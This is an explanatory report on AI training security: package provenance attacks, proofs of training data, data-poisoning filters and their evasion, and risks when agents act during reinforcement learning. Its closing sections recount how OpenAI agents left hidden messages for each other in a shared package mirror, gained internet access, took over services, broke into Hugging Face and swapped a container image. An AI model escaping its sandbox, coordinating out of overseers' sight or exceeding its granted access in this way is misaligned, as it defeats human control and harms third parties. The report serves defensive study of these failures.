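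A bill of materials lists an artifact's components. For an AI model, these can include the datasets, the base checkpoint, the software packages and the training settings. The list is most useful after an incident. After the PyTorch Lightning attack, for example, a company with complete lists could have identified within minutes every model it had trained with the malicious versions. But the list's accuracy depends on the information its author enters, and Spoczynski and colleagues warn that a producer may deliberately omit or misdescribe a component.

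### Malicious packages with valid provenance

On 1 June 2026, attackers infected 32 JavaScript packages that the software company Red Hat publishes on npm, the main index for JavaScript code. They used a worm called Miasma, self-spreading malware that stole credentials and used them to infect more packages. Microsoft (2026) counted more than 90 malicious versions, and Wiz (2026) put the packages' combined downloads at about 80,000 a week.

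The packages passed all the usual trust checks, according to *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* (Proulx, 2026), a first-hand analysis published on the day of the attack. They had valid SLSA provenance, and npm accepted them as coming from Red Hat. In a separate analysis, Microsoft confirmed that the provenance signatures were authentic.

Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-006 Supply chain compromise of @redhat-cloud-services npm packages* (2026) traces the attack to malware in an extension for the VS Code editor, which compromised one developer's GitHub account. Changes to the main version of Red Hat's code required a review by someone else, so the attacker created separate branches, which are parallel copies of the code used for unfinished work. Proulx recovered nine of these branches, each of which had existed for between 1 and 73 seconds.

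Each branch contained a fake workflow file that made GitHub build and publish the malicious packages. Under npm's trusted publishing system, a project registers the organisation, the repository and the filename of the workflow that may publish its packages. The system doesn't check which branch the workflow is on unless the project adds a restriction. The attacker gave the fake file the same name as the real one, so npm accepted the packages. Proulx hadn't seen Red Hat's settings, but inferred that the company hadn't added the restriction because publishing from arbitrary branches worked.

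The provenance records accurately named Red Hat's repository, the attacker's branch and the exact version of the code. Anyone who had checked the branch name would have seen that it wasn't a release branch, but most tools check only that a package has valid provenance from the expected repository. Provenance identifies the process that built a package, but users still have to decide whether they trust that process and the code that went into it.

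PyPI's trusted publishing also ignores the branch by default, so Python packages, which matter more to training teams, have the same weakness. A company can reduce the risk with two checks that the attacker's branches would have failed. It can have its package mirror accept only packages built from a release branch or tag, and it could also require signed evidence that someone reviewed the source code, which SLSA's newer source code rules support.

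Checking the branch wouldn't have stopped a related attack three weeks earlier. On 11 May, attackers published 84 malicious package files from TanStack, a popular set of JavaScript tools. They planted malicious code in a file cache that several builds shared, and TanStack's real release workflow loaded that code. The code then took the workflow's identity token from memory and used it to publish the packages. The resulting provenance listed the correct repository, workflow and main branch.

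According to SLSA's analysis, a level 3 build service would have prevented this attack by isolating the cache. npm's built-in provenance meets only level 2, although several news reports described the TanStack packages as level 3. Level 3 probably wouldn't have helped Red Hat, because the attacker there didn't need to interfere with another build. Even a perfectly isolated service would have built the malicious code from the attacker's branch and recorded its origin correctly.

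Ordinary monitoring could have caught the TanStack attack. Both workflow runs that published malicious packages ended in failure, and a failed run shouldn't produce a release. SLSA estimates that an alert for releases from failed runs would have detected the problem within minutes. An independent party could also build the package from the same source code on separate machines and compare the results. The malicious TanStack files would have differed from a clean build, and Wiz found that the malicious Red Hat packages didn't match the company's source code either.

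The attackers behind Miasma also adapted to scanners. According to NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case*, a second wave on 3 June infected 57 packages and moved the command that starts the malware from the installation script to a build configuration file. Most security tools examined only the installation scripts. Microsoft found that the malware could also limit itself to automated build machines, so a sandbox that looked like an ordinary laptop might have recorded nothing suspicious. The later attacks planted files in code repositories instead of packages. These files ran when a developer opened the folder in VS Code or an AI coding tool, so a gate for packages would have missed them.

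Red Hat reports that none of its products contained the malicious packages. The company also strips installation scripts from packages before adding them to its web console, which would have disabled the first wave regardless of the packages' provenance.

### Recording how a model was made

An independent rebuild is a strong check for software, and it is practical because compiling a package takes minutes. Rebuilding a large model could take months and cost millions of dollars, so researchers have looked for ways to collect evidence during the first and only training run.

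Atlas, a system by Spoczynski and colleagues at Intel, relies on trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a processor that isolate a program's memory even from the machine's administrator. They can also produce a signed measurement of the software that started inside them. At each stage of the pipeline, Atlas hashes the inputs, runs the job in a protected environment, hashes the outputs and signs a record with a key protected by the hardware. Each record contains the previous record's hash, so a reviewer can follow the chain from a finished model back to the raw data and detect whether someone swapped a checkpoint between two stages.

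The team tested Atlas by fine-tuning both BERT, a small language model from 2018, and a model that ranks search results. These tests are weak evidence of how Atlas would work in large training runs, where GPUs do nearly all the work. Atlas protects data on its way to the GPU, but its developers acknowledge that attesting GPUs and other accelerators was still a challenge. Gan and Ghodsi note that NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell chips support protected execution, which could make this less of a problem for companies with recent hardware.

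A signed measurement covers only a program's starting state, so Chantasantitam and colleagues built EVOLVE, which also provides evidence, called output lineage, that only the requested operation wrote the output. EVOLVE adds a check to nearly every instruction that writes to memory and marks the evidence as invalid if anything else writes to the output. So far they have tested it only on small classifiers making predictions on ordinary processors. The overhead depended on how often a model wrote to memory, and training a large model involves an enormous number of writes, so the approach is still far from able to cover a training run.

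### Checking files at GPU speed

Most of these schemes need hashes, and hashing large files is slow on an ordinary processor. Gan and Ghodsi report that it can take 26 seconds for GPT2-XL, a model with 1.6 billion weights. That delay is acceptable once, but Gan and Ghodsi want every model and dataset checked each time a program loads it. A check at download wouldn't detect an insider's later change to the file in the company's own storage.

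Sentry hashes the weights on the GPU. It divides them into small blocks, hashes thousands of blocks at once, and combines the hashes in pairs until one remains. This was up to 269 times faster than the ordinary method.

Training data is harder to check because programs shuffle it, and an ordinary hash depends on the order of its input. Sentry hashes each example separately and adds the results together, which gives the same total in any order. It keeps a separate total for each supplier, so a team can tell whose data has changed. However, Sentry can't complete a total until it has hashed the last example. By then the model has already trained on any altered data, and the team would have to return to an earlier checkpoint. A team that can't accept this risk should also hash the whole dataset before training starts.

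### Proving which data a model was trained on

A chain of signed records is convincing only if the machine that signed them was trustworthy. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) considers a harder case, in which the trainer may be lying. It defines a proof of training data as any procedure that lets a trainer convince a verifier that certain data produced a set of weights.

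One method for checking claims about training data uses the fact that a model briefly becomes unusually good at predicting text it has just seen. A verifier with access to the checkpoints can test each one for this effect on the data the trainer claims to have used at that point. The trainer must also commit to a random seed beforehand so that they can't choose a convenient one later.

This is fairly good evidence that the trainer used the declared data, but much weaker evidence that the trainer used nothing else. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) points out that a model can show the expected effect for all the declared data and still have trained on extra poisoned data. The extra data could be tiny, since 250 documents were enough for a simple backdoor in experiments by Souly and colleagues. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) notes that the method doesn't work for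 reinforcement learning, where much of the data doesn't exist until the model produces it.

The more rigorous approach is to replay the training. A verifier takes the checkpoint from before a training step, repeats the step with the declared data and compares the new weights with the recorded ones. If the weights match exactly, no undeclared data could have influenced that step.

### Why an honest replay may not match

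Two runs of the same training program usually produce slightly different weights, even without tampering, because computers round the result of almost every calculation. Rounding can make a sum depend on the order of addition. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If the computer adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101.

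A GPU splits long sums among thousands of parallel calculations, and different models of GPU split them differently, so their results can differ slightly. *Hawkeye* (2026) notes that results can vary even on the same hardware if the timing of the calculations changes. These differences carry over into every later training step. A verifier could accept small mismatches, but an attacker could then hide small changes among them.

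A team can remove most of the variation between training runs on one system. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes how fixed random seeds and special software settings make training repeatable on one platform and software version. This generally doesn't work across different types of GPU or versions of the training software. A verifier would therefore need the same hardware as the trainer, which is inconvenient for an outside auditor but easy for a company checking its own runs.

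In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) got around this restriction by writing a library that adds numbers in the same order and rounds them in the same way on every supported device. It calculates each random number from the seed and a position, so the result doesn't depend on how many processors share the work. The order of the training data is fixed in a similar way. They used the library to train a model with 1.6 billion weights and published the data, the code and a checkpoint for every 100 steps. Anyone can replay a single step on a home computer and compare the result bit for bit.

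Replaying the entire run on one such machine would take far too long, so Donaghy and colleagues want many volunteers to check different steps. Their guarantee covers the whole model only once volunteers have checked every step, because a single unchecked step is enough for an attacker.

Liu and Sharma accept this limitation in exchange for speed. While the model trains, their software writes a signed record of each update with a hash of the data and compact fingerprints of the weights before and after. The fingerprint at the end of one update has to match the one at the start of the next, which prevents anyone from swapping the weights in between. The software also replays a random selection of updates. If it replays 1% of them, an attacker who tampered with 250 updates has a 92% chance of being caught, but one who tampered with a single update has only a 1% chance.

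The practical version of their system also depends on a program that runs on the trainer's own machine and signs the records. Its code is deliberately hard to read, and Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer can't copy or alter it. This is a strong assumption if the attacker is a state with months to study the program.

Zero-knowledge proofs would avoid such assumptions. They let a trainer prove mathematically that a calculation was correct without revealing the data or weights, but they are still far too slow for large models.

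| System | Reported by | Tested on | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas | Spoczynski and colleagues | Fine-tuning BERT and a search-ranking model | Less than 8% more training time |
| Sentry | Gan and Ghodsi | Small image and text datasets | 13% of data-loading time for images and 5% for text, compared with 41% and 76% on an ordinary processor |
| EVOLVE | Chantasantitam and colleagues | Small classifiers making predictions | On average 1.07 times the normal run time for decision trees and 2.13 times for neural networks |
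| Training Witnesses | Liu and Sharma | Training a model with 2 billion weights | Up to 19% more time and 11% more memory |
| ReplayAudit | *ReplayAudit* (2026) | Fine-tuning models with 7 to 14 billion weights | 9 to 13% more time |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Chantasantitam and colleagues | Logistic regression, a very simple model | 518 to 4,200 times the training time |

ReplayAudit comes closest to what a company needs when it pays a contractor to fine-tune a model. The contractor keeps sealed records, and the company replays a selection of the steps. In the tests, all 2,100 replayed steps matched exactly, and simulated audits of 15,000 honest records produced no false alarms. A slowdown of about a tenth is acceptable for fine-tuning, but it would add roughly $10 million to a $100 million pre-training run. None of these systems has a published test at that scale.

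A team can use less compute by hashing and signing each checkpoint, the list of data files and the order in which the model read them, then replaying steps only when it has reason for suspicion. This wouldn't catch a careful attacker during the run, but it would give investigators most of what they need afterwards, provided the team also kept the software versions it used and access to the same type of GPU.

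Exact replay can't detect poison in the approved data, because repeating the steps produces the same backdoored weights. ReplayAudit includes declared poison in its simulations as a negative control, a case that the audit isn't supposed to catch. Someone has to examine the data itself to find the poison.

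## How much poisoned data can screening remove?

The amount of poison a filter removes depends mostly on the attack. In recent tests, filters removed every poisoned example from some datasets and fewer than one in twenty from others. Developers designed most web-text filters to improve quality by removing spam and broken pages, so these filters remove poison only if it looks similar.

### Six ways to screen text

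A source rule accepts or rejects text based on its origin, for example by blocking a list of websites. It can stop poison that looks normal, but only if the developer knows which sources are bad. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, studied tools that feed junk or deliberately wrong text to AI crawlers. Common Crawl had stored 564 distinct documents from three sites whose addresses Reddit users had posted, so a developer could have blocked those sites. It had also stored 4,353 from two sites that none of the posts mentioned.

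Deduplication removes near-copies, so it works against attackers who reuse text. One of the three sites reused a small pool of pages, and deduplication reduced its 179 captures to 55 distinct documents. The other two sites generated new text for each page or request, and deduplication removed only 16 of their 525 captures.

Anomaly scores measure how unusual an example is compared with the rest of the data. Perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, is a common choice. These scores help only if the poison is unusual in the way the developer expects.

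A classifier is a small model that scores text by its similarity to labelled examples. A classifier trained on examples of known attacks can recognise close variants of them. Many developers instead use classifiers that predict quality, and well-written poison scores well on these. Zhang and colleagues tested text from Poison Fountain, a service that generates readable documents with deliberate errors. The quality classifier for DCLM, a public web dataset, scored 42.6% of this text above its threshold, compared with 11.2% of real English web pages.

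A developer can also ask a large language model to judge whether each example is harmful, false or out of place. The model can take meaning into account, which simple rules can't, but it often misses subtle errors. When Zhang and colleagues asked six language models to find the defects in Poison Fountain's output, the models' agreement with human labels ranged from 0.16 to 0.57, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The human reviewers' agreement with one another was 0.92.

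The last method compares models trained on different subsets of the data. If every model behaves oddly except the one trained without a particular supplier's files, those files are the likely cause. This can work even if every example looks harmless, because it tests how the data affects a model. But testers who don't know a backdoor's trigger may see no difference between the models.

Splitting the data too finely can also hide an attack. If a developer divides a corpus containing 250 poisoned documents into ten random parts and trains a model on each, each part will contain about 25 of them. Souly and colleagues found that 100 documents were too few to create their backdoor, so all ten models would probably look clean. Leaving out one source at a time avoids this problem but requires a new training run for each source, which is practical only for small models or fine-tuning sets.

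### How many documents an attacker must plant

Suppose an attack works once k poisoned documents reach the training set, and a filter has recall r. Each poisoned document then has a 1 − r chance of getting through, so the attacker must plant about this many:

n = k / (1 − r)

With k = 250, which was enough for the simple gibberish backdoor, a filter with 99% recall raises n to 25,000, and one with 99.9% recall raises it to 250,000. At 99% recall, an average of 250 out of 25,000 planted documents get through, so an attacker who plants that many falls short about half the time. For a 95% chance of getting at least 250 through, the attacker needs to plant about 28,000.

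The formula's most important assumption is that the filter catches each poisoned document independently. In practice, one attacker's documents usually have a lot in common, so a filter may catch nearly all or nearly none of them. Suppose a filter's 99% recall is an average over 100 styles of attack, and it catches everything in 99 styles and nothing in the other. An attacker who finds the style it misses needs only 250 documents. If the filter is public, the attacker can look for that style before posting anything. Shared features can also help the defender, since finding one document may lead to the others.

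The value of k also varies. The command-running backdoor that Hu and colleagues tested barely appeared with 2,500 poisoned documents, and even if k were 2,500, screening with 99% recall would force the attacker to plant 250,000. In *Phantom Transfer*, the attack's success depended on the share of the data that was poisoned, so k would grow with the dataset.

Banerjee and Aarne make the same calculation in tokens. They assume a model with 5 trillion weights trained on 100 trillion tokens, and an attack that needs 250 documents of about 1,150 tokens each, or 287,000 tokens in total. To get that many tokens past a filter with 99% recall, the attacker would need 29 million poisoned tokens. With 99.9% recall, the attacker would need 287 million. These totals equal the same 25,000 and 250,000 documents.

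They conclude that filters need extraordinary accuracy, because 287 million tokens is only 0.00029% of the corpus. That percentage makes the attack look easier than it is, since the attacker has to place 250,000 documents regardless of the corpus's size. Most documents on the public web also fail to reach the training set for other reasons. Based on figures from Graf and colleagues, an attacker needs roughly 6,000 comments to get 250 past text extraction and ordinary quality filters. Adding a poison filter with 99% recall would raise this to about 630,000, again assuming independence.

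High recall is most useful for small datasets. Boisvert and colleagues needed about 100 poisoned traces to backdoor a customer service agent. To get 100 past a filter with 99% recall, a dishonest vendor would have to plant 10,000, a fifth of a 50,000-trace file. Someone who read 20 random traces from that file would have about a 99% chance of seeing a poisoned one, though they might not recognise it if it was subtle.

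### When nearly everything flagged is harmless

In a corpus of ten billion documents, a filter with a false positive rate of 1% would flag about 100 million harmless ones. If an attacker planted 25,000 documents and the filter caught 24,750 of them, only about one flagged document in 4,000 would be poisoned. At a minute per document, one person would need more than 800 working years to read everything flagged. At least half of the flagged documents would be poisoned only if the filter flagged no more than about one harmless document in 400,000.

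Developers can't review flagged web text by hand, so they have to delete it or keep it automatically. They can usually accept losing 1% of a huge corpus, but higher recall can require removing much more. In *DETER* (2026), a study of ways to keep a model from learning a subject, a filter had to remove 20% of the corpus's tokens to catch 99% of medical documents, and only 45% of the documents it flagged in testing were medical. Medical text is easy to recognize and has plenty of labelled examples, so a poison filter would probably have to remove even more for the same recall.

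Automatically deleting every flagged document also means nobody learns an attack took place. Staff could group the flagged documents by website or shared phrase and read a few from each group. Thousands of poisoned documents with a common origin might then stand out, even though they make up a tiny share of the total.

Banerjee and Aarne suggest narrowing the search to data that causes a specific dangerous behaviour, such as writing insecure code. They consider this easier than finding all poisoned data because there may be few catastrophic behaviours. A narrower filter should also flag fewer harmless documents.

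False positives are much less of a problem in fine-tuning. If a filter wrongly flags 1% of 50,000 traces, a person could read those 500 in about a day.

### What recent filters caught

Ordinary quality filters barely distinguish poison from normal data. Zhang and colleagues ran Poison Fountain's code through the filters for StarCoder2, an open model that writes code. The filters kept 93.6% of it, compared with 95.0% of unfiltered code from GitHub. Human reviewers found fabricated facts, misused functions or broken logic in 66.5% of the Poison Fountain samples they checked, and in 65.2% of the samples that passed the filters.

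The share of Poison Fountain's text that passed screening depended on the pipeline. The filters for C4, an older web dataset, kept 50.8%, while those for the newer FineWeb kept 13.0% and DCLM's kept 0.1%. DCLM's filters also kept only 0.2% of genuine technical documentation, so their apparent 99.9% recall came from rejecting the format, not from detecting errors. For junk pages that the team built to imitate a real site, one change in punctuation moved the share that passed FineWeb's filters between 16.4% and 91.9%.

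Zhang and colleagues didn't train a model on this material, so they can't tell how much harm it would do. But they also tested the pipelines on data from three published attacks that are known to work. Poisoned examples got through at rates within 6.4 percentage points of those for their clean counterparts, and in some cases at higher rates.

Graf and colleagues found something similar with planted comments. Dolma 3's general rules kept 28.8% of the pages containing them, its language filters kept 40.4% of those, and its quality filter kept 47.1% of the pages that were left, so 5.5% passed all three stages. For pages with ordinary comments, the figure was 7.2%. These filters make an attacker's work harder, but mainly because they discard most web pages.

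Filters designed to find poison can do much better, at least on known attacks. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, examine the gradient of each fine-tuning example, which is the change it would push the weights to make. They expect a harmless example to push mostly in a few directions, and a poisoned one to push in many because it teaches both the normal task and the link to the trigger. GradSentry takes the 16 strongest directions in the gradient for the model's output layer, divides each one's strength by the total to get shares p₁ to p₁₆, and calculates

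H = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + p₁₆ log p₁₆) / log 16

H is near 0 if one direction dominates and equals 1 if all 16 are equally strong. The filter flags examples that score above a threshold, which it normally places in the dip between the low-scoring and high-scoring groups.

Zhao and colleagues tested GradSentry against four attacks on each of four question-answering datasets, with 10% of the data poisoned. It caught every poisoned example in all 16 tests. Its scores on one dataset, WebQA, imply that only about 55% of the examples it flagged were poisoned and that it flagged roughly 9% of the harmless ones. If 0.1% of the data were poisoned, the same false positive rate would mean that only about 1% of the flagged examples were poisoned.

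An earlier gradient-based filter, GraCeFul, caught about 89% of the poisoned examples in WebQA and flagged almost no harmless ones. The poisoned examples it missed were too few to teach the model the backdoor, which failed every time. So catching every poisoned example is not always worth the extra false positives. These attacks all taught the model to add a malicious link to its answer, which is fairly easy to notice, so the results may not apply to subtler behaviour.

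An anomaly filter can also catch less poisoned data than random flagging would. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) tested a filter that flags text with high perplexity, using a threshold that allowed at most 5% false positives. It caught 2.8% of the poisoned questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, and none of those with triggers based on meaning. Flagging questions at random would have caught about 5%. The poisoned questions were easier to predict than the clean ones, so the filter mostly flagged clean text.

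Language-model judges have had mixed results. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested one on poisoned contributions that resembled ordinary examples from the same field, and it caught 4.1% of them. Three anomaly detectors caught at most 40%, and most of their configurations caught nothing. In *Phantom Transfer*, by contrast, a judge and a simple word-frequency filter each caught every example of an older attack whose examples contained a made-up word.

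A filter can wrongly remove clean data even when several measures of suspicion agree. *TraceGuard* (2026) found this by testing a filter for images and captions on clean datasets, where anything it removes is a false positive.

| Filter | Poisoned data | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder2's quality rules | Poison Fountain code | 6.4% | 5.0% of ordinary GitHub code |
| High perplexity | MMLU questions | 2.8% | At most 5% |
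| GradSentry | WebQA, 10% poisoned | 100% | Roughly 9%, calculated from its scores |
| Word frequency, in *Phantom Transfer* | Older attack with an odd trigger word | 100% | 3.6% on a separate clean dataset |
| Language-model judge, in *Phantom Transfer* | Same older attack | 100% | 7.8% on a separate clean dataset |

Data that passes strong screening can still poison a model. *Phantom Transfer* found that a model could pick up a hidden preference from screened data, even if another company's model had written that data. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) showed that data could pass a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses in production and still make a small research model misaligned. A filter's recall on known attacks is therefore a poor guide to its recall on new poison designed to evade it.

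### Protecting and testing the filters

Attackers can design poisoned data to evade a filter much more easily if they can run the filter themselves. Banerjee and Aarne therefore recommend keeping filtering methods secret, and also dividing the work among separate teams. But secrecy makes it harder for outside researchers to find weaknesses, and developers of open datasets give up secrecy when they publish their filters. A reasonable compromise would be to publish the general method and keep the thresholds and some of the filters private.

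An attacker with internal access could also replace a filter with a weaker one or poison the examples used to train it, so the filter's training data needs the same protection as the model's. Banerjee and Aarne recommend requiring several people to approve each update and recording every change in a tamper-proof log.

Staff can check that a filter still works by planting samples that it ought to catch. If they plant 200, a filter with 99% recall should miss about two, while one that someone has weakened to 90% should miss about 20, so a general loss of recall is easy to notice. The test wouldn't reveal a change that lets through only one kind of document, unless the samples included that kind.

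The people who maintain the filter shouldn't know which samples are tests, since an insider who knew could weaken the filter and make sure it still caught them. Staff also need a separate list of the test samples' hashes so that, before training begins, they can remove any the filter missed.

### Why synthetic data needs a record of its author

Through subliminal learning, a model can pick up another model's traits from synthetic text that shows no sign of them, so a filter that reads the text may have nothing to detect. The effect is strongest when the two models are closely related, and a developer without a record of which model wrote the text might not know that they are.

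The record should cover every generating model, because screened data has also passed hidden preferences between unrelated models. It should include each model's exact version and instructions, since a harmless model can produce biased data if someone tells it to. If investigators later find a backdoor in one of these models, the developer can remove everything it wrote. Banerjee and Aarne warn that a compromised model could otherwise pass a secret loyalty to its successors through the data it writes for them.

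### Stopping poison at the source

Controlling sources has a major advantage over filtering because it doesn't depend on recognising poison. If outsiders can't add text to a page, they can't poison it with a comment, however convincing the comment is. Graf and colleagues suggest that developers remove comments when they extract text, or filter them more strictly than the rest of the page. Developers could also give less weight to pages where anyone can post without logging in, and compare snapshots of a page to find newly added comments.

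Website software could also prevent some of this. WordPress runs 85.2% of the pages with comments in the sample, so if its developers required a login or limited how fast people can post by default, the change would cover much of the web. An attacker could still create accounts, but posting hundreds of thousands of comments would take longer.

Source controls also have costs and gaps. Discussions between strangers, particularly answers to technical questions, provide some of the most useful text online, and removing all of it would make a model worse. Trusted sources can become malicious when someone steals an account or buys an expired domain. Protecting a few famous sites isn't enough, because Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, while planted comments could reach about twice that share of Common Crawl.

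Filtering is better suited to the open web, where a developer can't check every author. It also works on text that is already in the archive, and it stops careless attackers with little effort. For purchased and synthetic data, source controls should come first, because the developer can demand records from a supplier and a small amount of poison can do a lot of damage. It is still worth filtering this data, since the files are small enough for people to read whatever the filter flags.

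### Testing defences against a determined attacker

*ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), from the research group Forethought, proposes contests to find out which combination of defences works. A red team tries to poison a model without being caught, and a blue team tries to detect the poisoning. The main concern is an attacker who gives a future AI system a secret loyalty, which the system then passes on when it helps build its successors.

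The proposal describes three levels of company security. Under Plan A, a company prevents anyone from swapping a deployed model, audits each trained model, and keeps a tamper-proof record of all its training data. Plan B leaves out the data record. Plan C includes only the audits, and Forethought suspects that leading companies are at this level today.

In Plan A, the blue team sets up the best available filters and audits, then leaves them unchanged while the red team attacks. If the red team fails, it gets more access and may add large amounts of data at any point in training, practise against the filters, or inspect the model partway through. Once an attack succeeds, the red team must keep its method fixed while the blue team looks for a defence. If better techniques aren't enough, researchers add security measures, such as hiding the filter's details or holding back data generated during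 training until someone has checked its origin.

This would be a much harder test than measuring recall on a published attack, and it would show which security measures are necessary. A contest with small models might still miss attacks that only work on more capable ones. Defences could also overfit to one red team, so Forethought wants them to work against new attacks as well.

Forethought would put about 55% of additional research effort into Plan B, 40% into Plan A and 5% into Plan C. It favours Plan B for now because companies may not have complete data records if very capable AI arrives within a few years, although it considers Plan A the better long-term solution. Plan C gets little because preventing model swaps is a job for ordinary security, not machine learning. These percentages are one author's judgement, from a self-described rough note. If the contests show that defenders can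 win only with a complete record of the training data, companies would need to start building systems to keep that record well before the most dangerous attacks become possible.

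## What changes when the model acts during training?

Filters and source records work on data that exists before training starts. In reinforcement learning with tools, the model produces much of its training data during training by running commands, editing files and opening web pages. Developers can't quarantine that data before the run, and the model's commands can also affect the machines around it.

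### A training step with tools

*Let It Flow* (2025) describes how teams at Alibaba trained ROME, an agent that writes software and works in a terminal. Each training step has three stages, called rollout, reward and training.

Suppose the task is to fix a bug in a small program. During rollout, the model writes a command, such as one that lists the program's files. A control program runs the command in a sandbox and adds the output to the text the model reads next. The model then writes another command, and so on until it submits its work or reaches a limit. Each attempt is called an episode.

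In the reward stage, a grader scores the episode. For the bug, it might run a set of tests and award 1 if they all pass and 0 otherwise. The training stage then uses the scores to update the weights.

A simple training method compares several attempts at the same task. It gives each attempt the value

Aᵢ = rᵢ − r̄

where rᵢ is the attempt's reward and r̄ is the average reward of the group. Training makes every action in an attempt more likely if Aᵢ is positive and less likely if it is negative.

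Suppose a task is impossible because someone forgot to include a file, and the model tries it eight times. In seven attempts it stops and reports the problem, and scores 0. In the eighth it finds the answer on a network it wasn't supposed to reach, and scores 1. Subtracting the average score of 0.125 gives the eighth attempt +0.875 and the other seven −0.125. Training then makes the break-in more likely and honest reporting less likely, even though no attacker was involved.

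### A boundary in both directions

Developers should treat every tool result as an external input. A web page comes from a stranger, an error message may come from an outside package, and a file may contain content from an earlier episode. Developers don't usually train the model to reproduce these results, but the results influence its actions, and training reinforces those actions if the episode scores well. Boisvert and colleagues used hidden instructions in web pages to poison a teacher model's traces. In reinforcement learning, the same instructions could poison the episodes of the model being trained.

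Any action the model takes could give it a way out of the sandbox. A command can contact another machine or write to storage that other episodes read. It can also use a service with more access to act for the model, and a firewall around the sandbox doesn't prevent this if it allows connections to that service.

Developers have good reasons to share services between sandboxes. The system that trained ROME can run tens of thousands of environments at once, and *Let It Flow* cites earlier work in which rollout accounted for roughly 70% of the cost of this kind of training. Giving each sandbox its own package server would add to the cost.

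ROME's developers ran each task in its own sandbox, so an agent that crashed or damaged its files couldn't disturb other tasks on the same machine. They also used a proxy to limit what each sandbox could reach on the network, partly to contain agents that misbehaved or that an attacker had compromised.

### How OpenAI's agents began leaving messages

In July 2026, OpenAI models got out of the environment where the company was evaluating their hacking ability and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. Agents had found their first way out two months earlier, during training runs. The main source for both events is OpenAI's technical report of 26 August.

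OpenAI ran each agent in a separate container, and many of these containers had no internet access. Agents still needed software packages, so OpenAI let them use an internally hosted package mirror, JFrog's Artifactory. Artifactory could reach the internet to download packages, and many workloads logged in to it with the same credentials.

On 8 May, an agent in a training run got a spreadsheet task that depended on Google Drive files it couldn't open. It tried to make Artifactory fetch them, which failed but left a file in the service. On 12 May, an agent in another training run needed a missing protein database file and left a note in Artifactory asking other agents to upload it. From the next day, other agents came across such notes and started writing their own. The shared credentials allowed agents to write files, so they didn't have to exploit a flaw to leave notes.

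By 26 May, agents had also used a flaw in Artifactory to make it request web pages for them, partly using information from the notes. This gave them indirect internet access in runs where OpenAI had meant to give them none. An internal team noticed both the messages and the internet access around then.

Training of a "highly persistent" model began on 11 June, according to a timeline by the software developer Simon Willison based on a talk OpenAI gave in August. That model matches OpenAI's description of the internal research model that later carried out most of the intrusion. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that, during a training run that contributed to this model, agents increasingly probed the systems around them and more often shared data with other agents without permission. Some of the probing earned a reward, which reinforced it.

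### From evaluation to intrusion

The later events took place in ExploitGym, an evaluation in which an agent must exploit a software flaw to obtain a hidden string called a flag. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability.

| Date in 2026 | Setting | What the agents did | What OpenAI noticed or did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12–26 May | Training | Left messages in Artifactory, then reached the internet through it | A team saw both in late May |
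| 26–27 June | Evaluation | Took administrator control of Artifactory | An alert led responders to the evaluation, but on-call staff advised that it need not stop |
| 4–6 July | Evaluation | Overloaded Artifactory | Responders found the takeover, rebuilt the service and removed the shared credentials |
| 8–13 July | Evaluation | Restored the message board, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI had resumed evaluations on 7 July and did not stop them |
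| 19–20 July | Evaluation | Took over a research cluster at OpenAI | An alert led staff to stop the evaluation and connect it to the break-in |

The rebuild on 5 and 6 July deleted the old messages and closed the routes responders knew about. Within two days agents were communicating through Artifactory again, this time by putting messages in folder names. Rebuilding the service also couldn't undo what the model had learned, and OpenAI had trained this model while both the message board and the internet route were working.

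The warnings were missed partly because staff did not pass on information. An internal team had seen the messages in May, and the responders on 27 June had identified the message board, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not recognize its significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several signs that models were leaving their test environments.

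Impossible tasks made the problem worse. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that couldn't solve a task turned to Hugging Face, which they thought might hold the answer. Many already had the correct flag but kept hacking because the evaluation's public code led them to expect that the grader would check how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the grader didn't check this, so the extra hacking gained them nothing.

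Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, before anyone had traced it to OpenAI. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a malicious dataset exploited two weaknesses in the systems that process uploaded datasets and ran code on one of those systems. The attacker then collected credentials and moved into several internal clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face's monitoring, which uses a language model to sort security alerts, had flagged the intrusion. The company found that the attacker had accessed some internal datasets and credentials, but saw no sign of tampering with public models or datasets. It also checked its own container images and packages and found them clean. It closed both weaknesses, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials.

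A compromised training job can evidently produce malicious artifacts as well as receive them. On 9 July, an agent replaced a trusted container image in OpenAI's Artifactory cache with its own, so that the machine it had been told to attack would run the agent's code. OpenAI found no evidence that any machine ran the altered image. If the agents had altered a popular public model, the damage could have spread to the pipelines of everyone who downloaded it.

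The evidence for what happened is stronger than the evidence that training caused it. Hugging Face's records match OpenAI's on two of the stolen credentials and on the outside account where the agents stored files. But the link to training is based on OpenAI's own review of its records. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research published an independent analysis, but Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July. That period excludes the training runs in which the behaviour first appeared.

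### The weakness and OpenAI's changes

Artifactory was dangerous because agents from separate runs could write to it, other agents could read what they wrote, and it had network access that the agents lacked. Separate containers couldn't isolate agents that all used the same service. Any shared service with all three properties creates the same risk, whether it is a package mirror, a web cache or a log store.

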